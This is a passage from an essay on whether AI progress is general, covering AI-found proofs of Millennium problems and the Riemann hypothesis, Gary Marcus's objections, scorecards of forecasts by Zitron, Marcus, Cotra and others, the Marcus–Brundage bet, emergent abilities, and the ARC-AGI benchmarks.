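METR's November report also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design tests of AI ability for its staff to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests. A year earlier, it had rated every model "clearly below the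 bar". Faisal notes that there were few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how quickly models are improving at them.

Sometimes a new model does worse on something that had seemed solved. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He had thought "those days were behind us". In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he finds Claude Fable 5.2 much better for hard tasks but no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday ones. Both posts rely on his own impressions and a selection of other people's, but the pattern is what we would expect if developers put most of their effort into hard problems.

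### Two readings of one score

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

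A proponent can correctly say that success rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. A critic can say, equally correctly, that the best agent's failure rate fell by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%, and that a client who sent it five projects would have about a 1% chance of getting five acceptable results.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. Without such a scale, no one can say whether a model is a big leap or a small step. A benchmark can show that Fable 5.2 is better than the agents of 2025, but how much better depends on what the score is used for. A score of 41% may be very useful to a client who can spot bad work at a glance, but worth little if checking a project takes nearly as long as doing it.

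### The proofs of 2026

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. Even a model that often hallucinates can therefore produce a proof people can trust.

This makes the success rate of a single attempt much less important. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of producing a correct proof, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly produce at least one. An agent with the same success rate would be useless for booking flights. But repeated attempts only work if the chance is above zero, so a proof obtained this way still shows that the system can find one.

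OpenAI used a very large number of attempts on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On 1 September 2026 it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost of the computation at $6–10 million. Over half of the text the model produced in the whole effort was on other problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one Millennium problem at the time.

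Two more results followed on 20 November. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, which OpenAI's proof had not shown. Alpöge also announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps he is still learning to follow.

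Mathematicians were impressed by the results but often unhappy with the proofs. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of OpenAI's 166 pages. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that a proof and the understanding of it are "now clearly two quite different things".

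### Marcus's answer and the replies

Marcus admires the Riemann proof but doesn't think it shows general intelligence. His first reason is that a brilliant mathematician, Alpöge, guided Claude for months. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have produced this proof alone, and he is probably right. But Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand some of the steps, so he can't have dictated them, and his guidance doesn't account for all of Claude's contribution.

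OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents seem to have had much less guidance, although mathematicians were already close to a solution. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew about his and Alpöge's approach, and the company denies using their work. The unit distance proof from Section 6 is a clearer example.

Marcus also stresses the role of tools. The Riemann proof relied on Lean and its library mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics written by hundreds or thousands of people. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable, which is a good reason to expect slower progress in those fields. But Lean only checks the steps of a proof, and a person or a model has to think of them. Lean and mathlib had existed for years before the proof, so they can't explain on their own why it came in 2026. OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model that solved the unit distance problem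 had used no proof checker.

Marcus wrote that the 250,000-page proof was "hardly elegant" and that nobody had yet drawn a new technique from it. The objection to its length soon weakened, because Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. The lack of new ideas is a more lasting complaint, and many mathematicians share it. Alpöge himself expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof.

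The proof reminds Marcus of Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which he describes as brute force that didn't generalise to much else. The comparison suits the 10,000 agents fairly well, but unlike Deep Blue, Claude also writes software and does freelance projects. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, and that it beat most specialised systems on a simulated two-armed robot. These results show that one model can improve at both mathematics and robotics, which was impossible for Deep Blue, though they don't show that practice in mathematics made the model better at robotics.

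*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 open problems that papers mention most, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might expect a large share of counterexamples if AI's results came mostly from brute force, since a computer can often search for a single case that breaks a conjecture. Among the top 100 problems, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

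This count makes it hard to argue that AI has one narrow trick, at least within mathematics. It doesn't show how often AI fails, because nobody has published a list of the problems the models tried and didn't solve. Marcus (2026) made a similar complaint in October, after OpenAI released a large batch of other results. He pointed out in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, the training or the procedure. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI's report was too vague to tell which.

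His strongest point is probably that success in mathematics may not transfer to fields where answers can't be checked automatically. METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's office work support this. The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against it, because no proof checker can determine whether a freelance project is good enough, and scores still rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had earlier found similar exponential growth in fields such as self-driving and computer use, from very different starting points. Progress outside mathematics and programming therefore looks real, but these results don't show whether it comes from transfer or from separate training in each field.

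Marcus adds that the proof barely moved Anthropic's share price. Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform the world trust the people who build it. A share price is weak evidence about how general a model is, because investors care about profits. A proof in pure mathematics could show a great deal about Claude's abilities without bringing Anthropic any customers.

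### Did Marcus narrow his claim?

Part of Marcus's answer follows from what he had said before. He writes that he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and they have. But an optimist could easily have predicted this too, given how developers train reasoning models. As he restates it, the prediction also only compared mathematics with other fields and set no limit on what AI would achieve in mathematics. It would have been just as correct if AI had stopped at school algebra and done even worse in other fields.

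He can also fairly claim the proof as a success for the hybrids he recommends, though Alpöge and Claude did the planning and the symbolic software only checked the result.

Marcus's claim about reasoning has become narrower. After the Apple study, he treated failures on the Tower of Hanoi as a "knockout blow" for LLMs. That view implied that LLMs would remain poor at long chains of exact reasoning, with or without a specialist to guide them. In November 2026 he put more weight on the specialist's guidance, the special tools, doubts about whether the results would transfer, and the lack of profit. The reliability figures support his complaint that current AI isn't trustworthy enough, but an agent that fails at half of its tasks may be close to the limit of its ability, or its users may keep giving it harder work.

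## How have scored predictions and bets turned out?

People often remember predictions as more accurate than they were, so a fair score has to be based on their original wording. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu scores the same predictions at 7%.

A prediction is easiest to score if it has a date, an outcome that other people can check and a scoring rule chosen in advance. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel and promised to review them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh review. Few people in this debate have been as careful. Among claims that can be scored, forecasts that LLMs would stop improving have failed, while forecasts that they would stay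 unreliable have mostly held up. Proponents have usually been right about the direction of progress but have missed many of their boldest deadlines.

### Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and runs a public relations firm, is one of the most widely cited AI sceptics. To score his predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list that didn't favour right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu dropped claims that were untestable, almost certain to come true or not yet due, and found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything".

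Luu says he has never been strongly for or against AI progress. He doesn't work for an AI company, and he owns shares in AI companies mostly through index funds, but he has argued since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI can take over. He clearly has little patience with Zitron. He wrote the piece after four hours' sleep, expects it to contain errors, and has already corrected one. Another reader might score individual claims differently, but the main examples are easy to check.

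Many of the predictions are about business. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", and its revenue then grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. He wrote that somebody at Google should have been fired for forecasting that its Gemini app would reach 500 million users. It reached 750 million. Luu defends him against critics who say he predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this claim out because it was nearly certain to be true.

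Unlike these claims, Zitron's claims about ability bear on whether LLMs have a ceiling. In *Godot Isn't Making it* (Where's Your Ed At), he recalls warning in March 2024 that generative AI had already peaked. In July he raised the concern that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was a dead end, partly because training data was running out. According to Luu, Zitron also claimed that hallucinations were about as rare as they would ever get.

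The models of 2025 and 2026 showed that Zitron's claims about a peak and about hallucinations were wrong, and so were his reasons for them. Developers found ways to generate new training data, and agents learned to run their own code and fix what failed. Luu had already pointed out in 2024 that a program could keep prompting a model for code until the code passed its tests. In January 2026, Zitron was still writing that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

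Zitron's certainty makes his record worse. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who was 60% sure and wrong scores 0.36, and someone who was 99% sure and wrong scores 0.98. Zitron doesn't give probabilities, but anyone who thinks a person should be sacked over a forecast is presumably very sure the forecast is wrong.

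He made his last clearly checkable predictions in November 2025. Luu found that most of the later ones were impossible to falsify or hadn't come due. When Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his errors since 2024, he replied that he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*

### Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus has a much better record, partly because he makes more modest claims. In *Review of past predictions*, he published 25 predictions at the start of 2025, sorted by confidence. A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct.

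About seven of those 17 predictions concern what AI can do. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, that agents would be far from reliable except perhaps in very narrow uses, and that humanoid robots would lack cognitive flexibility. He also wrote that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would each "continue to haunt" generative AI. All of this seems right for 2025. But the last three predictions are as broad as the labels in Section 4, and would have come true even if errors had become much rarer. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), an investor's record of his own forecasts, notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

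His most informative technical prediction was that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Jessica Taylor marked this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of other people's forecasts. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the ten.

In 2024 he also correctly predicted that GPT-5 would not appear that year. He gives himself "a possible asterisk" for o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December. The asterisk is important because, although he correctly expected pure scaling to run into trouble, developers found another way to improve the models. Someone who inferred from his forecast that progress was about to stall would have been wrong.

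His financial predictions have done less well. In 2024, he doubted that OpenAI would get another large funding round, but it raised money at a valuation of over $150 billion, and he admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors". He thought, with medium confidence, that 2025 could well be the year valuations started to fall, but Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) reports that they reached $500 billion that October. He was right that companies building the models would make little or no profit in 2025, but investors cared less about this than he expected.

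People can bet on the AI market without betting on AI's abilities. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) agree that AI will develop more gradually than forecasts of AGI in 2027 suggest. But Remmelt gave himself about a one in four chance of winning a bet on a crash by the end of 2026, while his opponent put that chance at about 4%. One of their criteria for a crash is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. According to Xinhua, that revenue was above $100 billion in the quarter Nvidia reported in November 2026.

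*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is the largest scoring of Marcus's claims, covering 2,218 from his newsletter. It found that he was right more often than wrong, and most accurate about specific technical faults. However, Claude and ChatGPT did the scoring, and nobody checked all their verdicts. In a discussion copied on frontpage, Goldblatt accepted that having LLMs judge claims about LLMs is circular.

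A commenter there suggested linking the claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less if Marcus had used it to support a false one. This would be a better test of the ceiling argument, because Marcus could be right about nearly every error he reports and still be wrong about what the errors imply.

### Deadlines that proponents missed

The table shows five forecasts for 2025 from people who expected rapid progress. The first four verdicts are Taylor's, and the fifth comes from *AI 2027*'s own grading.

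| Forecast | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei: within three to six months, AI will write 90% of code | False |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem | Did not happen |
| A user called chatgpt21: 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects | Best score 37.2% |
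| *AI 2027*: 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Musk made his forecast in April 2024. Marcus publicly disagreed, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Taylor adds that "smarter than any single human" is hard to judge when a system is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

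Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a clear date for his forecast about AI-written code but didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure it. Taylor calls the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and rejects counting lines as a measure, because an AI can write most of the lines while people do most of the difficult work. AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the date.

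Two of the other forecasts also gave dates that were too early. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about eight months after McLau's deadline. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with the help of tools. A proponent could say that these forecasts were merely early, but Zitron's defenders say the same about him. One way to treat both sides equally is to compare how long something took with how long the forecaster said it would take. A one-year forecast that comes true after two years is bad for setting next year's budget but still decent for planning over a decade. The speech researchers in Section 2 were much further off, since they expected to wait a few years and it took about thirty.

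*AI 2027* did somewhat better than this. Overall, progress ran at 65% of the pace the scenario described, so two years of forecast progress would take about three. Part of the score doesn't measure AI ability, since Intelligibberish also includes company valuations, which reached the expected $500 billion four months late. The score also applies to the scenario, which didn't quite match what its authors believed. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in late 2025 that their timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", a remark that Transformer included in *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). The scenario could therefore be wrong even if their own forecasts were right.

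Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, predicted AGI by 2027 and computing clusters costing a trillion dollars. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) found that his clearest miss was revenue, which he expected to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion. A second scorecard, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, warns that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so scorecards favour quantities over the strategic claims that may matter more. Claude did much of the work on both scorecards.

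### Cotra's ten forecasts

In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five categories. She gave AIs about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In August she scored all ten forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two LLMs.

| Task | Her forecast | Status on 13 August |
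|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Close |
| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably met |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
| Match a top player at a new card game, Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not met |
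| Organise a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Not met |
| Make a short film of festival quality | 20% | Not met |
| Make an excellent text game or visual novel | 20% | Not met |
| Write a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science | 20% | Met "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she felt AIs were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected.

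The ten results alone don't show this. Her probabilities implied that AIs would have done between three and four of the tasks by mid-August, assuming they were equally likely to succeed at any time of year. She counted two clear successes, one probable success and one success in spirit. The last is debatable because several people told her that agents could find new theorems but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper.

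Her numerical forecasts are better evidence that progress was faster than she expected. She predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of December, but by early March this already seemed much too low to her. She also predicted that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would rise from 154 to 169. Epoch reported a score of 174 in November, so with several weeks left, the index had already risen a third more than she predicted for the whole year.

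A year earlier, her errors had mostly gone the other way. She overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025 and underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, predicting $17 billion a year when it reached about $30.5 billion. Her bias isn't consistent enough to correct her next forecast by a fixed percentage.

Cotra also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Even so, the wording can shift, as when her target for Slay the Spire 2 went from a win rate like a top player's in her January post to one like that of a top player with 50 hours of practice in her August post. The change made no difference here because agents fell well short of both targets, but a similarly small change could decide a closer case.

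### Changes of mind

Taylor's review includes one of her own predictions, which closely resembles the argument from repeated failure. In 2023 she gave an LLM a word puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain repetitions. She wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if a model solved that exact prompt by 2025, but that "probably something nearby that's easy for humans" would remain unsolved. She later marked this prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

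She may have judged herself too harshly, since "something nearby" could cover many puzzles, and models in 2026 still failed the car wash puzzle by advising people to walk there. But few people in this debate have done as plainly what she did, which was to see a failure, expect others like it to last, and then decide she had been wrong.

Other forecasters have changed their minds more than once, as Kokotajlo's group did. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in October 2025 of "overpredictions" in the industry and spoke of a "Decade of the Agent". By Willison's account, models released a month later made coding agents dependable enough for daily use. Karpathy could still be right about the decade, but anyone who took his remark to mean that agents would improve little in the next few months was soon proved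 wrong.

A change of mind is better than none, but it isn't much evidence by itself. Many forecasters read the same announcements and try the same models, so if ten of them change their minds in the same month, they may all be responding to one release. A change of mind is stronger evidence if the forecaster said in advance what would cause it, as Ruthenis did with mathematics.

### Who gets scored

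People mostly score forecasters who are already famous, and being extreme can make a forecaster famous. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that crisp, provocative positions attract more attention than balanced ones, and that the attention then makes the people who receive it more extreme. Taylor sees a similar effect among proponents. Most of the predictions she checked for 2025 overestimated AI, but people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect something impressive. So Zitron's and Musk's errors aren't a good guide to what typical sceptics and optimists believed.

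Surveys avoid some of this problem because they also include people who aren't well known. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded a large survey in which AI experts gave dates for 32 milestones, and found that overall they had got the pace of progress "just right", though it acknowledges that deciding when AI first reached a milestone is often a matter of judgement.

Most individual records are also too short to separate skill from luck. If Cotra gets four of her five 80% forecasts right, she will have done exactly as well as she predicted. But someone who is right only half the time would have a 19% chance of getting at least four right. The State of AI Report has a longer record, with 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses from 2018 to 2024. We can't tell whether 31 out of 59 is good without knowing how likely the events were, and the report didn't give a probability for each one.

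### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus's best-specified prediction won't be settled until after the end of 2027. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The tasks are:

1. Watch a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters without making anything up.
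2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert.
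7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that software can check.

If AI can do at least eight, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On the money alone, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for this to be a good bet. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

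A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. The panel can count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. One system doesn't have to do all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Even if it does the seven easier ones, it must also write the books, write the screenplays or make the discoveries. A commenter on the bet pointed out at the time that these tasks go beyond what most definitions of AGI require.

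The judges haven't ruled yet, so no task has officially been met. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of them, "or maybe any". Results from 2026 make at least one task look much closer to being met. For the tenth task, the two men suggested a test in which a system would have to correctly convert all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. AI systems have since written computer-checked proofs of far harder results, but a few such proofs don't guarantee a perfect score on 20 ordinary papers.

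The video game task is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that AI can learn a small game quickly. But Planned Obsolescence reports that agents with software built specially for Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. For the coding task, Luu says he spent minutes of his own time getting AI to write a new text-search engine with its own compiler. But he is an expert, and the bet requires AI to reliably produce bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert.

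Books and screenplays look further off, since Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor in August 2026, so the scientific discovery is probably Brundage's best hope. Alpöge's guidance may disqualify the Riemann proof, which makes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof the stronger candidate. The judges would have to decide whether a famous theorem counts as a scientific discovery, and whether a proof can shift a paradigm before anyone has found a new idea in it.

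## What would count as evidence of a qualitative change?

People who say that AI has changed in kind may mean that progress has broken from its earlier trend, that systems have gained a new kind of ability, or that developers have found a new way to build them. Any of these can happen without the others. Lifland and his colleagues shortened their forecasts in November 2026 mainly because the trend had sped up, while Marcus has spent decades asking for a different method, so they can reasonably disagree about whether a result is impressive.

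New abilities can appear while a trend stays steady. METR's time horizon for software tasks grew at a fairly steady rate from 2019 to 2024, and in those years LLMs went from being unable to write a working program to routinely writing short ones. A trend can also break without any new ability or method, for instance if a company spends several times more than usual on a larger model of the same design.

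A different method can also appear without better results. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solves visual puzzles by searching for rules that describe them compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which the best LLMs now score above 90%. Its computing cost only $0.000035 per puzzle, so the method could still be useful where cost matters. Combining AlexNot with the neural network that won a 2025 contest raised the network's score from 24% to 31.53%, which is modest support for the hybrids Marcus recommends.

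### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, we can't infer much from a failure by today's models about what larger ones will do. That weakens the critics' argument, but proponents still can't promise that any particular ability will arrive.

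According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps are a "mirage" that appears only when researchers score models in certain ways. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

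| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a test gives credit only when all of them are correct. As a model's accuracy per step rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its test score barely changes. When accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.95, a smaller gain, the score goes from 11% to 60%. A researcher who graded only finished answers would report a sudden new ability, even though grading each step would show steady improvement.

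The jump matters to someone who needs all ten steps done, but it doesn't show that anything new happened inside the model. Anyone who had measured the individual steps could have predicted the jump. The same arithmetic explains why a failure can seem permanent for several model generations and then disappear quickly.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps in performance but not others. For example, when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the copies sometimes fall into two groups, one that learns the skill and one that doesn't. An average over all the copies would look like gradual progress even though no single copy improved gradually.

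The 2024 paper on stacked attention heads gives a cleaner counterexample, the retrieval problem. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and it needs a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval problem of a given difficulty. A model that is one layer short can't solve the problem until its developers add a layer. Nobody knows how many everyday errors have this kind of cause. If some do, they could persist for several model generations and then disappear without any change of method.

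### A break in the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score was 154 when Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. The best score therefore rose 20 points in ten months, compared with the 12 or so expected from the trend, which put it about seven months ahead.

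GPT-6.2 Astra, built by a different company, roughly tied that score a week later. So a fluke in testing one model is an unlikely explanation, and the two scores together are decent evidence that the trend has changed.

They are much weaker evidence of a new ability, because an index like this also rises when models do familiar things more reliably. Some apparent breaks in trend will also occur by chance, because many people are watching many charts. If someone follows 20 unrelated measures, and each has a one in twenty chance of seeming to break its trend when nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A break is more convincing if someone named the measure in advance, as Cotra did with this index, or if separate measures speed up together. METR's time horizons have also been growing faster, though Naam's estimates for real work inside the laboratories have lagged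 behind them.

### Better at the same thing, or able to do something new?

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad mostly reflected an improvement in reliability, though many people saw them as a sign of a new ability. Models from OpenAI and Google each solved the same five of the six problems. A coach of the US team had rated the difficulty of those five between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. In May 2025, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and in 2024 an older, specialised Google system had solved one rated 40.

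The five problems AI solved were too easy to show a new ability, and the sixth was so hard that AI's failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. A problem of intermediate difficulty that needed some creativity would have been much more informative. The 2026 contest came closer to providing this test because AI solved its hardest problem, as Cotra recorded.

The essay suggests that researchers can generally tell the two kinds of improvement apart by testing what the older model can do with many attempts. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries and its successor solves it every time, the successor is more reliable. If the older model fails in ten thousand tries and the newer one usually succeeds, the newer model can fairly be said to have a new ability. Researchers rarely run this comparison, partly because ten thousand attempts at a hard problem are expensive.

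Epoch AI did admire one aspect of the 2025 result, which was that all five proofs were free of logical gaps. The models wrote them in ordinary language, which no program could check automatically, and submitted only one answer to each problem. Mathematicians have unusually clear standards for a proof, but the models still succeeded just outside the domains where machines check the answers.

### The ARC puzzles

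François Chollet has proposed a test for a much larger change, the arrival of AGI. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he writes that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. His ARC puzzles are an attempt to find such tasks, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has released three versions of them.

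In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and almost no knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape.

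ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, can press a few keys and sometimes click cells, and gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The table shows how LLMs have done on each version. The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of late November 2026.

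| Version | Released | Time a person needs | Early LLM score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 30 seconds | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3 to 5 minutes | 3% (o3) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | A few minutes, at most about 20 | Below 1% | 100% |

LLMs did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up their models more than ten thousandfold between 2020 and early 2024, yet even GPT-4o scored only 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

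Chollet called o3's result "a qualitative shift in AI capabilities" and wrote that "architecture is everything". The first claim is well supported, because a great deal of earlier scaling had achieved little. The second goes further than the evidence, because Chollet could only guess how o3 worked, and DeepSeek later built a reasoning model without changing the basic design of its network. The main changes seem to have been the training and the long reasoning before each answer. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training when it published the result.

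Both critics and proponents could reasonably have claimed o3 as a success for their view. On these puzzles, critics were right that making LLMs bigger would not be enough, and proponents were right that developers would find a way past the problem while still building LLMs.

### Why the foundation replaced each version

Chollet and colleagues admit to serious faults in ARC-AGI-1. Entrants in a 2020 contest together solved 49% of its private puzzles, mostly with programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules, so nearly half of the puzzles may have rewarded computing power rather than reasoning. The organisers of four contests between 2020 and 2024 also used the same 100 private puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores, each of which gave entrants a little information about the hidden puzzles.

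ARC-AGI-2 had a different weakness. A program can check the answers, so a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on its own correct solutions, millions of times over. In its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes this happened to both earlier versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, in its reasoning, matched numbers to colours the way ARC does, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much seeing them raised its score.

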